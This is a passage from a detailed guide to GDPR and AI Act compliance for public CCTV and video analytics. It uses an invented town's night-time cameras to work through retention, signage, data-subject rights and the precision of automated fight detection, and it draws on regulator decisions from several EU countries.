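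These cases do not show how common the problem is, because regulators and courts mostly see systems that someone has complained about. If an official drops a camera during an assessment, there is no complaint and no case. Better figures are hard to obtain because controllers need not publish a DPIA, and they need not send it to anyone unless a high risk remains. ECNL says that DPIAs go unpublished and in practice do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively. The EDPB calls publication good practice if the controller leaves out sensitive details, such as security information.

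The AI Act will improve transparency a little. Public authorities that use a high-risk system from Annex III must register it in an EU database, with summaries of the FRIA and of any DPIA. Law enforcement entries go into a non-public part of the database, which will include many of the systems that worry critics most.

An outsider with access to the documents can often tell whether the assessment influenced a particular system. The EDPB's template records when the controller completed and approved the assessment, and the date of the purchase contract is usually easy to find. If a town signed for 12 cameras in March and finished its DPIA in June, the assessment could hardly have changed the number. A record of rejected options also suggests that the assessment mattered. A DPIA that explains why the town dropped eight proposed cameras, and what it tried before approving the other four, is unlikely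 to be an afterthought.

The law itself has a weakness, because the controller scores its own risks and must consult the authority only if those scores stay high. An official who wants to avoid a delay of up to 14 weeks can lower a score, and the authority may never hear of it. National rules requiring consultation on every large public camera system would remove that temptation, but they would also mean more work for authorities and longer waits for towns.

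## Signs, camera settings, storage and the rights of people filmed

Suppose the example town improves the lighting, the assaults continue, and the council approves cameras 3 to 6 for a year. They will film the night-bus stop, the taxi rank and the path between them from 22:00 to 04:00. The installer needs camera settings, the public needs signs, and someone at the town hall has to answer people who ask for footage of themselves.

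### What the cameras see and hear

According to the EDPB, a controller's need to film generally ends at the edge of its own property. For example, a bookshop worried about vandalism should not film the street or the premises next door. If filming only its own property would leave it unprotected, the controller may include the immediate surroundings, but should consider blocking out or pixelating the parts it does not need.

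On a public square, a property line is little help in deciding what cameras may film, so the town has to decide from the purpose of the surveillance. It should mask anything unrelated to assaults at the bus stop, the taxi rank or the path, such as the windows of flats above the rank. The installer should set the masks in the camera itself, because a mask that covers only the operator's screen leaves the windows in the recording. Someone should also check the view again in winter, when bare trees may expose more windows.

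Sound recording needs a separate justification. The EDPS prohibits it for EU bodies in principle, and allows it only as a back-up for access control outside office hours. None of the 42 EU bodies the EDPS reviewed in 2012 reported recording sound. Microphones at a night bus stop would pick up people talking about their health, families and work, and would add little for an operator who can already see a fight. *1.600 Euro Bußgeld gegen Restaurantbetreiber* (Holzhofer, 2026) lists a €1,600 fine in July 2026 for a Spanish restaurant whose cameras recorded sound and had no signs.

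### Watching live or opening a recording later

The EDPB considers live viewing usually unsuitable for preserving evidence, but a controller that only needs to react may not have to record. One EU body in the EDPS review chose not to record from a camera that pointed at a street, out of respect for passers-by.

The town needs both live viewing and recording for its purpose, but it can set different access rules for each. Operators may watch the live pictures, but the software should open a recording only after they enter a reason, such as a suspected assault, a police request or a request from someone who was filmed.

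### From 30 days to 72 hours

The EDPB expects controllers in most cases to erase footage after a few days, ideally automatically. People usually discover damage within a day or two, and the owner of a small shop would normally notice vandalism the same day, so 24 hours is enough for that shop. The longer the storage period, especially beyond 72 hours, the more the controller must justify it. The controller must also set a period for each purpose.

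National storage limits may differ. The Dutch limit, for example, is four weeks. Such a limit is a maximum, and a town that keeps footage for less time must still show that it needs each day. When three EU bodies told the EDPS that national law required them to keep footage for more than a week, it replied that national laws more often set a maximum. The EDPS's own standard for EU bodies is at most seven days, or 48 hours where cameras unavoidably film passers-by outside a building.

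The town can find its own figure by asking the police how soon people reported last year's incidents. Suppose the answer is as follows.

| Storage period | Night-time assaults reported in time (of 36) | Bicycle thefts reported in time (of 120) | Night-time crossings on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 30 | 78 | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | 34 | 102 | 3,000 |
| 7 days | 35 | 115 | 7,000 |
| 30 days | 36 | 120 | 30,000 |

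Each year, a 72-hour limit would lead the town to erase footage of two assaults before anyone reported them. A seven-day limit would preserve the footage of one of them but store more than twice as many crossings. A thirty-day limit would preserve both but store ten times as many crossings as the 72-hour limit. The town can defend 72 hours, particularly since an operator who sees an assault can save the clip immediately, no matter how late the victim reports it.

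Bicycle thefts take longer to discover because commuters leave bicycles at the station over a weekend. If the town brings back the cameras at the racks, it could argue for storing their footage for seven days, but the thefts would not justify keeping footage of the taxi rank any longer.

Several EU bodies defended longer storage periods by pointing to late reports and slow police requests. The EDPS answered that police who know about a seven-day limit will ask sooner. This argument is persuasive for the police but much less so for victims, who may wait weeks to come forward out of fear or shame, whatever the sign says. The town can help them better by telling operators to save the footage whenever they see a fight or an injured person. It should log each saved clip in a register, with a date for deciding whether to keep it. Only twelve of the EU bodies had such a register.

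A recorder may keep footage longer than the policy allows. One EU body attributed its 30-day retention period to police delays, but its audit suggested a technical reason. Its recorders overwrote the oldest footage only when they ran out of space, and kept some of it for more than 30 days. The town could easily make the same mistake. A disk large enough for 12 cameras filming round the clock for 30 days holds 8,640 camera-hours. Four cameras filming six hours a night record 24 camera-hours, so they would take 360 days to fill the same disk. To prevent this, the installer has to set the recorder to delete footage by age.

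### Two layers of information

The EDPB lets controllers inform people in two layers, because a sign cannot hold everything the GDPR requires them to be told. The warning sign gives the most important information, including who is filming, why, what rights people have, what affects them most, and where to find the rest. The second layer contains the full information, which the controller must also offer on paper or in another non-digital form. People should be able to read the second layer without entering the filmed area.

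The sign must also mention anything that would surprise people, such as sending footage to third parties or storing it. If it mentions neither, people may assume that someone is only watching live. For the square, the town could write:

> We use video surveillance at the night-bus stop, the taxi rank and the path between them from 22:00 to 04:00 to call the police to assaults and keep evidence of them. Staff watch live. We erase recordings after 72 hours unless they show a suspected assault, in which case we may give them to the police. The controller is the Town Council (telephone, email, data protection officer). You may ask for a copy of your images, ask us to erase them, or object. Full information is on the poster in the station entrance or available by scanning this code.

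Signs should be at about eye level on every approach, including the station exit, so that people see them before they are filmed. They need not show where each camera is, but people must be able to tell which area it covers, so that they can avoid it or adapt their behaviour.

Bitkom (2019), the German digital industry association, objected that signs with as much information as the draft guidelines called for would need print too small to read. It wanted signs to focus on telling people that they are being filmed and where to learn more. The example above shows that the content can fit in about 100 words. Bitkom is right that few people in a hurry will read even that much, so the hours and the area should be in the largest type.

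Copying an old template is risky. The EDPS's 2010 sample notice begins "For your safety and security", a purpose that the EDPB has since rejected as too vague.

### Cameras that people cannot see

A sign on a lamp post works for a camera that stays in place, but a body camera moves with its wearer. Pingen's *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (2026) describes how Stockholm's public transport company equipped its ticket inspectors with body cameras that recorded images and sound throughout their shifts. A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026) states that the cameras overwrote the recordings after one minute unless someone kept them. PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules* reports that the Swedish authority fined the company 16 million kronor in 2021 for several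 GDPR breaches.

The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly. Article 14 of the GDPR, which covers indirect collection, often lets a controller inform people later, and sometimes not at all if the effort would be disproportionate. Article 13 covers data collected from the person and requires the controller to inform them at the time. The Court of Justice rejected the company's argument on 18 December 2025, in case C-422/24. *GDPR* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, explains that observing people is direct collection, even if they do nothing and do not know they are being observed. Passengers must therefore receive certain information immediately.

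The Court also accepted the two layers for body cameras, and the press release refers to the EDPB's guidelines. Controllers of fixed cameras can therefore rely on the layered approach with more confidence, but they cannot wait to inform people until they have a reason to look at the footage.

Informing bystanders is harder with smart glasses, since people may mistake the camera for ordinary eyewear. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, warns of "near invisible or hidden" recording. The household exemption can cover a private wearer, as it covers a tourist with a camera, but never the manufacturer or the provider of a linked app. Where these companies are controllers, they must inform bystanders themselves rather than leave it to the wearer.

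Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports the EDPB's view that the recording lights on current smart glasses leave many bystanders unaware. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, suggested alerting them with bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs. The statement offers preliminary reflections, not full guidelines, so manufacturers still have no agreed standard for how visible a light must be.

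Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position on camera glasses. The GDPR changes that member states support could make it easier for companies to train AI on such recordings, Soares adds. If a town's wardens wore camera glasses on the square, the town would be the controller, and a sign about four fixed cameras would not cover the glasses.

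### Asking for a copy, and asking for erasure

Anyone filmed may ask the controller for a copy of the footage. If a recording exists when the request arrives, the controller should give the person access to it. Cameras that only show live pictures leave no footage to provide afterwards.

People who request their footage have to help the controller find them. In the EDPB's example of a shopping mall with 30,000 visitors a day, the person should give the time they passed, to within about an hour (the draft had allowed two). If the mall opens for 12 hours, about 2,500 people still pass in an hour. On the square at night the figure would be about 170, so the shorter hours also make requests easier to answer.

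The controller should blur other people before it hands over a copy of the footage. Bitkom called this an enormous and disproportionate effort, and pointed out that searching the footage means processing everyone else's images again. The EDPB acknowledges this further processing, but does not accept other people's privacy as an excuse for refusing legitimate requests. The effort depends largely on the place. Blurring a minute of footage from a taxi rank at 01:00 takes an afternoon at most, while an hour from a crowded mall could be unmanageable. A controller that can show it cannot identify the person must say so, and should state which area and cameras were involved. It may charge a reasonable fee for excessive or manifestly unfounded requests, or refuse them.

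A town that has a month to answer a request for footage but erases recordings after 72 hours can unintentionally delete the footage before it replies. If a request arrives on the second day and a clerk reads it on the fifth, the recording is gone. Whoever opens the mailbox therefore needs to be able to have the footage saved the same day, including at weekends.

The right to erasure matters less when storage is short. The EDPB gives the example of a shop that films its outside wall because of vandalism. If a passer-by asks the shop to erase the footage of them walking past, it must do so, since nobody damaged the wall at that moment. On the square, the footage would usually be deleted automatically before such a request. The right matters more for saved clips and published footage. A controller that has put a recording online must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it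 that the person wants it erased. Blurring a face counts as erasure if nobody can reverse it.

### Objecting on a street nobody can avoid

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on a public task or a legitimate interest, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests. The EDPB says people may object when entering the monitored area, while in it or after leaving.

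Under paragraph 106 of the EDPB's guidelines, a controller without compelling grounds may film an area where people are identifiable only if it can stop the camera at once when someone objects, or can make sure that everyone approves before entering. The second option applies only to places that people have no right to enter as citizens.

The second situation can never apply to a station square. The first is hardly workable there either, because there is no attendant to object to, and an operator who switched the cameras off would have to guess when the person had left. If one in a hundred of the 1,000 people who cross each night objected, and the cameras were switched off for five minutes each time, they would be off for 50 minutes out of 360. The town's right to film therefore depends entirely on compelling grounds, a term that the EDPB expressly declines to define in these guidelines.

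Bitkom criticised the same passage in the draft. It argued that a shoplifter could send an accomplice to object and then steal unrecorded, and that a system cannot leave out one person without first recording enough to recognise them. It wanted crime prevention to count as a compelling interest despite any objection, and objections to what happens after recording to be assessed separately.

The accomplice's objection would have little chance of success under Article 21, which requires grounds relating to the objector's own situation and allows compelling grounds for the processing to override them. Bitkom's proposed general exception also goes too far, because most cameras in public places exist to prevent crime and almost nobody would be able to object. Its idea of treating recording and later use separately is much better, and the town could adopt it without waiting for new guidance.

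Suppose a woman has left a violent partner who works for the control-room contractor. The town might have compelling grounds to keep filming the bus stop, since it cannot switch off the cameras for one passenger, but it would have none for letting that man watch her. It can bar him from the system and erase the footage of her journeys each morning unless it shows an assault. The town's DPIA should describe such measures, and the second layer of information should say whom to call.

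When police run cameras for law enforcement, the people filmed cannot object under Article 21 of the GDPR, because the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead and contains no right to object. Where the GDPR does apply, objections to software that analyses the footage raise further difficulties.

### Logs and security

Besides the access log, the EDPB expects encryption, protected cables and transmission, and procedures for withdrawing access. The EDPS adds that the log should identify who viewed, copied, altered or deleted footage, and that visitors should not be able to see the monitors.

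Local authorities often fail at basic data security. *Cybersécurité des collectivités territoriales*, from France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, announced ten sanctions for poor data security. Loupia (2026), in *Votre mairie protège-t-elle bien vos données ?*, puts the fines at €3,000 to €20,000 and mentions remote access without two-factor login and contractors with too much access. The cases concerned general computer systems, but a camera server on the same network, with the same contractor, would have the same weaknesses.

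### How well operators comply

The best compliance figures are old and come from bodies that had good reason to comply. For its review of February 2012, the EDPS examined documents from 42 EU bodies, 29 of which controlled their own systems. Only two had signs with all the required content, although the guidelines included a sample. Eighteen bodies supplied a policy or a draft and said they had put it online, but the EDPS searched their websites and found relevant information from three. Storage periods ranged from 72 hours to three months, except for one of five years.

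The EDPS then visited 13 bodies in Brussels in June and July 2012. Twelve had signs, but only one notice was complete. Three bodies had published a policy online.

Recent national checks are narrower, and none gives a comparable compliance rate. In September 2026 the Cypriot authority announced on-site spot checks of cameras in restaurants and entertainment venues, according to ΚΥΠΕ's *Έλεγχοι σε επιχειρήσεις εστίασης και ψυχαγωγίας για κάμερες από Αρχή Προστασίας Δεδομένων* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Estonian inspectorate warns employers against constant camera monitoring* (2026) reported in November that complaints about workplace cameras in Estonia rise every year. One company had watched its staff continuously to check their activity and attendance without telling them why. The increase in complaints may reflect worse conduct by employers or better-informed employees.

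Outside the EU, Israel's State Comptroller audited municipal cameras that enforce parking and bus-lane rules. קריסי (2026), in *האזהרה*, reported in June that municipalities had stored pictures sharp enough to identify passers-by and sometimes kept filming when there was nothing to enforce. According to צח (2026), in *מבקר המדינה*, municipalities had not published their enforcement policy as required, and some also used the cameras for security.

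### Warning signs for visitors and auditors

Anyone can test a system by walking through the filmed area, noting the time and asking for a copy of the footage. Some other faults are visible without a request, and an auditor can find the rest in a few minutes at the recorder.

| What someone notices | Who can notice it | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows only a camera symbol or "for your safety" | Visitor | No specific purpose, or no named controller |
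| The first sign hangs beneath the camera | Visitor | People learn of the filming too late to avoid it |
| The sign mentions only a building, but a camera faces the street | Visitor | Misleading information about the area |
| Staff at the desk know of no information sheet | Visitor | The second layer exists only on paper, if at all |
| People in the queue can see the monitor | Visitor | Unauthorised people can watch |
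| The oldest recording is older than the sign states | Auditor | The recorder deletes when full, not by age |
| Masks vanish during playback | Auditor | The system hides areas only on the live screen |
| Several operators share one login | Auditor | The log cannot show who viewed what |
| Saved clips have no entry in a register | Auditor | Nobody decides when to erase them |
| Someone asked in time, but the footage was gone when the town replied | Auditor | Requests do not stop automatic deletion |

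## Adding automated analysis of behaviour and appearance

Suppose the firm that supplies the four night cameras also offers the town video analytics, software that extracts information from images, such as counts, events, appearance or identity. The software would alert the operator to fights and let staff search the recordings for, say, a woman in a red jacket. Because the cameras would still film the same people at the same hours, a councillor might assume that the approval for the cameras also covers the software.

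Permission to record video does not cover automated analysis of it. The GDPR counts any operation on personal data as processing, and analysing a recording is a different operation from making it. Analysis also creates new information, since software can describe every passer-by within seconds and store the descriptions, even if nobody ever watches the recording. The town therefore needs a purpose for the analysis, a law that allows it, and evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. Alerts about fights might fit the purpose the council wrote for cameras 3 to 6. A search by clothing goes further, since the council approved the cameras for calling the police and preserving evidence, not for finding people.

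According to CNIL's legal summary *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), for example, a French council may not run software on its street-camera footage to catch people dumping rubbish unless a law allows that use, even if the cameras have a valid permit.

### Five functions, from counting to following

The EDPB considers simple counting algorithms less intrusive than complex biometric technologies. Most products for public places fall between the two. The table orders their functions by how much they reveal about an individual.

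| Function | What the software extracts | Special-category rules (GDPR, Article 9) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A number of people in an area | Do not apply | Not listed as high-risk |
| Detecting objects or events | A bag left behind, a person on the ground, someone in a closed area | Do not normally apply | Not normally listed as high-risk |
| Judging behaviour | Posture and movement, with a label such as "fight" | Do not apply unless the label reveals, for example, an illness | High-risk if the software infers emotions or intentions from the body |
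| Searching by clothing, sex or age group | Tags for every figure on film | Do not apply to sex or age; apply to ethnic origin or religion | Clothing not listed; sex and age probably high-risk; some sensitive traits banned |
| Following one person across cameras | A signature of the person's appearance | Apply if the software recognises people by physical characteristics | High-risk if it counts as remote biometric identification |

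Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, unless one of its exceptions applies. It covers video footage when a controller processes the footage to deduce such information. The EDPB gives the example of working out the political opinions of identifiable people at an event. Footage is not covered merely because it shows someone in a wheelchair. Where Article 9 applies, the controller needs one of its exceptions as well as a legal basis, and cannot argue that people made the information public by walking in front of a camera. For police, the Law Enforcement Directive allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary.

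Biometric data are a special category only if they relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, they come from specific technical processing, and the controller uses them to identify someone uniquely. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that they allow unique identification. Software can therefore fall outside Article 9 of the GDPR and still be high-risk under the AI Act.

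Counting raises the fewest problems, although the software still has to process images of identifiable people. Detecting events is similar as long as the alert describes the scene. But at a station at night, a "person on the ground" alert will often mean that someone is sleeping there, and it will draw an operator's attention to the same homeless people that the town's impact assessment tried to protect.

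Behaviour analysis commonly reduces each figure to a skeleton of joints and compares its movements with examples that developers have labelled as punching, kicking or falling. The wording of these labels matters legally because the AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. "Aggressive" and "about to steal" describe a state of mind, whereas "punch" describes a movement. The Act's recitals exclude plainly visible gestures and expressions unless the software uses them to infer an emotion. The Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and bans it at work except for medical or safety reasons. The square is a workplace for the cleaners, so the town could not use such software to check on them by inferring their moods. Before signing, the town should ask what each alert label means and what footage the developers used to train the software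 to apply it.

Appearance search requires software to tag everyone in advance, even if an operator searches only occasionally. On the square, that would mean storing descriptions of 365,000 night-time crossings a year, or about 3,000 at any time if the tags are deleted with the footage after 72 hours. The EDPB puts sorting by sex or age outside Article 9, using the example of a shop that varies its advertising and creates no biometric templates, the numerical descriptions that software compares to recognise someone. The AI Act is stricter and lists biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, which probably covers sex and age group because discrimination law protects both. It bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to deduce race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with an exception for law enforcement. A search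 for headscarves might fall outside that ban because a scarf is not part of the body, but Article 9 would still apply if the town used the search to find Muslim women.

The most intrusive of the five functions is following a person from camera to camera. According to La Quadrature du Net (2024), a French digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, the software combines clothing, build, height, skin colour, accessories and other features into a signature that is unique among all the people on film. It can then find the same person on another camera or at a later time without knowing their name. The group alleges that the French police and transport companies already use such software widely, and considers this illegal.

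The EDPB holds that a controller who wants to use physical characteristics to detect a person re-entering an area intends from the start to identify that person uniquely. Build, height and skin colour are physical characteristics, so a town should treat this function as biometric, and the conditions are then nearly as strict as for facial recognition. Suppliers may argue that clothing is not a biometric trait, which would be a fair argument if the software analysed only clothing.

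### CNIL's position on "augmented" cameras

CNIL has published more on these functions than most authorities. In July 2022, after a public consultation, it adopted a position on what it calls "augmented" cameras. *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces* summarises CNIL's definition of them as cameras with AI software that extracts various kinds of information from the video stream. Face recognition falls under separate rules.

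Whether automated analysis is allowed depends mainly on how the results are used. According to ActuIA, a French trade publication on AI, software that produces only anonymous statistics could already be used. CNIL has since set out the conditions. The software must produce only aggregated, anonymous figures, and its purpose must not be directly operational, so it can inform later decisions but not trigger an immediate one. For example, a metro operator can measure how full its trains are and show passengers the emptiest.

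The town could count people at the night-bus stop on the square for a month and use the totals to plan next year's timetable. It could not rely on the same rules if it used the count to send a warden to the stop whenever more than 50 people were waiting.

Most other uses conflict with the right to object, because the software analyses everyone in view and cannot exclude a person who has refused. CNIL therefore requires a legal text that sets the right aside, justifies doing so and provides safeguards. It now accepts that a public body can adopt such a text itself in areas the law assigns to it, except for policing. Under the French constitution, only Parliament can authorise uses for detecting or prosecuting offences, so a mayor who wanted alerts about fights would have to wait for an act.

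CNIL applied the same reasoning to shops in July 2025. Some tobacconists had installed cameras that scan customers' faces and show a green or red light depending on whether the customer seems to be an adult. ActuIA's *The CNIL opposes the use of smart cameras to estimate customers' age* reports that the authority considered the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because they only estimate age and may be wrong. Mondaq's *Surveillance or safeguard* adds the objection that people would have to accept facial analysis just to buy something.

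CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?* explains that the authority also supported and supervised about ten suppliers during the interior ministry's tender for the Olympic trial, and gave them initial feedback on their products in July 2023. This helps suppliers learn early what they must change, but CNIL may later have to judge products it advised on. CNIL calls for a democratic debate on whether society should have such cameras at all.

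### Spain's warnings to two town councils

On 6 October 2026 Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) announced formal warnings to two town councils, in files AI-00170-2026 and AI-00171-2026. Such warnings concern processing that has not started. According to AEPD (2026), one project included face detection or recognition. The other would detect people and vehicles, generate metadata, and allow searches for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, optionally starting from a photograph.

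That second list closely resembles what a supplier might offer the invented town. Its last item deserves the most attention because the council could buy face recognition without realising it. The software performs an appearance search if it compares only the clothes in the photograph, but face recognition if it compares faces.

The AEPD accepts that well-designed AI can make public bodies' work more effective, but it holds that the availability of a technology does not justify its use, which must serve a specific purpose and pass a test of necessity and proportionality. It wants data protection to shape the purchase, selection and configuration of a system. A council can remove a search function most cheaply before it signs the contract.

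### The French Olympic experiment

France is the clearest example of a legislature writing rules for this technology. Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse footage from existing street cameras and drones during large sporting, recreational and cultural events, where there was a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could alert staff in real time to eight kinds of event:

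- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle moving in the wrong direction
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- outbreaks of fire

The list does not include fights. A French town could not have used the law to detect night-time assaults on an ordinary station square, even though municipal police were among the permitted users.

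According to CNIL, the law prohibited biometric processing and automated links to other personal data. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Users had to send their impact assessments to CNIL, keep a register of what they did after each alert, and obtain an authorisation limited in time and place from the prefect, the state's local representative.

The human-rights commission, CNCDH (2024), remained concerned about the trial, which it saw as a new stage in a surveillance apparatus that France has been building since 1995. It noted that the country had an estimated 90,000 public-security cameras. State funding for such cameras was due to triple over five years.

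An independent committee evaluated the trial and found that results depended heavily on the type of event and the site. The software was best at detecting people in prohibited areas, particularly in enclosed spaces such as metro stations, and it detected movement in the wrong direction fairly well. Results for crowd density varied. The software was unreliable for abandoned objects, and the trial gave little support for using it to find weapons, fires or people who had fallen. These differences make sense because a closed corridor has a boundary that software can check, and almost any crossing of it is a real intrusion, whereas a suitcase on a platform may be dangerous, lost or only briefly unattended.

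Dumont and La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, reviewed the law for the Senate in February 2025. According to the Senate's summary, the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping or abandoning the system. All the users, including the Paris police, the two main transport companies and the town of Cannes, had praised the technology. The evaluation committee had found no infringement of public liberties in the trial's design. The users' praise is weak evidence, however, because they were not the people being filmed and did not have to compare the software with extra staff or better-placed cameras.

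The trial expired on 31 March 2025. The Constitutional Council struck out a first attempt to extend it because the clause had too little to do with the bill that contained it. Parliament later revived the experiment in legislation for the 2030 Winter Games. In a debate in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a member of its law committee expected the experiment to end in 2028, when Parliament would have to either pass a new law or give up the technology. The member also quoted the evaluation committee's view that the public was "insufficiently informed".

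A report by the Assemblée nationale supports a bill, rewritten to include the Olympic law's safeguards, that would allow algorithmic video in shops. The bill would extend a model first adopted against terrorism at stadiums to shoplifting, before the trial has shown that the software works well. Even if the same safeguards can be used in shops, preventing shoplifting cannot justify as serious an interference with rights as preventing a threat to life.

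### Mannheim, Hamburg and Berlin

German police have concentrated on behaviour. In Mannheim, the police and the city began a trial in December 2018 with a Fraunhofer research institute, which develops software to recognise movements such as hitting and kicking. An alert is meant to bring up the relevant camera so that an officer can decide whether to send a patrol. The developers had to teach the software to tell fights from harmless contact such as hugs. The project was still a trial at the end of its planned five years.

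Hamburg tested similar software for three months in 2023, using four cameras on the Hansaplatz, a square near its main station. The city resumed testing in September 2025, after changing its police law to let the police train software on their own recordings. These trials are better evidence of how much work the software still needs than of how well it performs. It is still unfinished after several years of development involving a specialist institute, so a small town that buys it will be taking part in its development.

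*Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet* (Kurz, 2026) describes Berlin's plans to go further. A pilot at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square, was to begin in the fourth quarter of 2026 and run for four weeks at first. Warschauer Brücke was due to follow by the end of the year, and Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park in 2027. Tests near the city hall, the interior ministry and the Jewish Museum were expected in the second quarter of 2027. For Kottbusser Tor alone, the state put the investment at €1,888,000 and annual running costs at €349,000, a total of about €3.6 million over five years.

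Police argue that the software will identify dangerous situations automatically. Berlin designates these squares as places with heavy crime, and nobody can watch every screen attentively for a whole shift. An alert that brings officers to a stabbing two minutes earlier could save a life. This argument depends on the software noticing what officers miss, which a pilot can measure.

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, criticises the plan, and the interview takes its title from a warning that it is becoming impossible to use public space anonymously. Kamp would not comment on the authority's current review but listed what matters in such systems: the training data, how well anonymisation works, detection rates, the basis in police law for each kind of alert, deletion, and the risk of discrimination. Kamp is also sceptical about compulsory checks by the commissioner's own office.

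Kamp's list is a good test for the pilot, but four weeks is too short to answer most of it. If Kottbusser Tor had two serious fights a week, the police would have only eight events. If the software caught six of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to above 90%. The political outlook was also uncertain. The Left and the Greens had challenged the police law in Berlin's constitutional court, and the Left, which had promised to cut back police video powers, won the most votes in September's election.

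### Trento's research projects

A town can break the law while it is still only developing such software, as Trento did in two research projects for which the Italian authority fined it. One project used social media messages as well as street footage.

The city argued that the work was scientific research and that it had anonymised the data. The authority replied that research is not among a town's official tasks and that the city had not shown any law that justified the processing. It found the anonymisation insufficient because people remained identifiable, and noted that the city had shared data with project partners. It also found that the city had not properly informed the public or completed an impact assessment before starting. It ordered the city to delete the data.

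The finding on anonymisation applies to any town that receives an offer to "only use anonymous clips" for training. People with blurred faces may still be recognisable by their build and clothing, and a recorded conversation can identify the speakers by what they say.

### How many alerts would be right

Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct. It depends on the software and also on how often the event happens.

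Suppose the supplier had sold its fight detector for the town's original plan, with 12 cameras running round the clock. The software detects 80% of assaults, and each camera raises one false alarm a day. With 48 assaults a year, it would produce 48 × 0.8, or about 38, true alerts and 12 × 365 = 4,380 false ones. Its precision would be 38 ÷ (38 + 4,380), or about 0.9%, so the operator would get about 115 alerts for every assault it detected.

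Even if the supplier reports its figures honestly, the software could be less precise in the square than in a demonstration. If the supplier showed 500 clips of fights and 500 harmless clips, and the software flagged 400 of the fights and 25 of the others, its precision would be 94%. Almost everything that happens in the square is harmless, so a larger share of the alerts there would be false.

Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, describe the same effect in the EU's screening of air passengers. Even with an assumed accuracy of 99.9%, the screening would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year. Removing bias from the software would not solve this, because the false positives occur when so few passengers are terrorists or serious criminals.

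| Change | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan: 12 cameras, all day | 38 | 4,380 | 0.9% |
| The software detects every assault | 48 | 4,380 | 1.1% |
| Police records miss two assaults in three, so 144 really happen | 115 | 4,380 | 2.6% |
| One false alarm per camera every ten days | 38 | 438 | 8.1% |
| Four night cameras, one false alarm each per night | 29 | 1,460 | 1.9% |
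| Four night cameras, one false alarm each every ten nights | 29 | 146 | 16.5% |
| The same four, with stricter alerts: half of assaults detected, one false alarm each every 30 nights | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, which makes little difference. Filming at the right place and time also helps, because three-quarters of the assaults happen in a quarter of the hours. Software that detects 80% of assaults on the four night cameras could raise only one false alarm per camera every 51 nights if half of its alerts are to be right. With the stricter setting in the last row, the software misses 18 of the 36 assaults.

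Low precision alone does not determine whether such a system is acceptable. If an operator needs 30 seconds to dismiss a false alarm, dismissing 4,380 of them takes less than 37 hours a year, and nobody on the square notices. A human check therefore prevents the most obvious harm, police running towards two people who are hugging.

Human review only partly solves the problem of false alarms. If the operator wrongly confirmed 2% of the false alarms and correctly confirmed all the true ones, police would go to 88 harmless scenes and 38 assaults, so about seven in ten visits would be mistakes. An operator who has dismissed 100 alerts in a row may also dismiss the next one, even if it is real. Human review cannot recover assaults that the software never flagged, except by chance. It also cannot correct unevenness in whom the software flags. If the software often mistakes dancing, an unusual gait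 or sleeping on the ground for trouble, operators will look at the same people repeatedly, even if they correctly dismiss every alert. Wernick and colleagues similarly criticise the Court of Justice for relying on human review of flagged passengers without addressing the number of false positives.

Public opinion is a poor guide to what false-positive rate is acceptable. In a survey of 1,550 adults in Finland by Wernick and colleagues, respondents tolerated a rate of 14.7% in air travel and 9.7% in sea travel. The rate on the square would be only 0.06% (4,380 false alarms among 7.3 million crossings), but more than 99% of the alerts would be wrong. The researchers suggest that the high tolerance may reflect Finns' trust in their authorities, or people's difficulty in weighing harm that falls on others.

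For the town, the useful measure is how many assaults the software would detect beyond those noticed by the operator who already watches four screens. Suppose the operator notices 27 of the 36 night-time assaults. Software that detects 80% of the remaining nine would add about seven, but it would also raise 1,460 false alarms and analyse everyone who crosses. The town could test this before deciding by comparing the operator's log with police records. If the control room missed hardly any assaults, the software is unnecessary. If it missed many, a second operator or a better camera angle might be enough without any automated analysis.

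### Whether analysis protects privacy

Suppliers and police sometimes present analytics as more private, arguing that software scans the footage and officers see only the few relevant seconds instead of watching everyone. This argument was part of the case for the Mannheim trial.

The claim has some merit, since live viewing can intrude more than recordings that nobody opens. An operator watches the square for 2,190 hours a year. If someone looked only when an alert came in, for 30 seconds each time, about 1,490 alerts would take about 12 hours. This would also spare people at the bus stop from being watched by a bored employee out of curiosity, which is a harm even when the employee breaks no rule.

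Automated analysis improves privacy only if it replaces live viewing. If operators keep watching the screens, everyone is subject to both. Even with the screens off, the software checks every person on the square for signs of a fight, and the law treats that as processing personal data whether or not a human sees the result. The town also keeps the recordings, so operators could return to ordinary viewing at any time.

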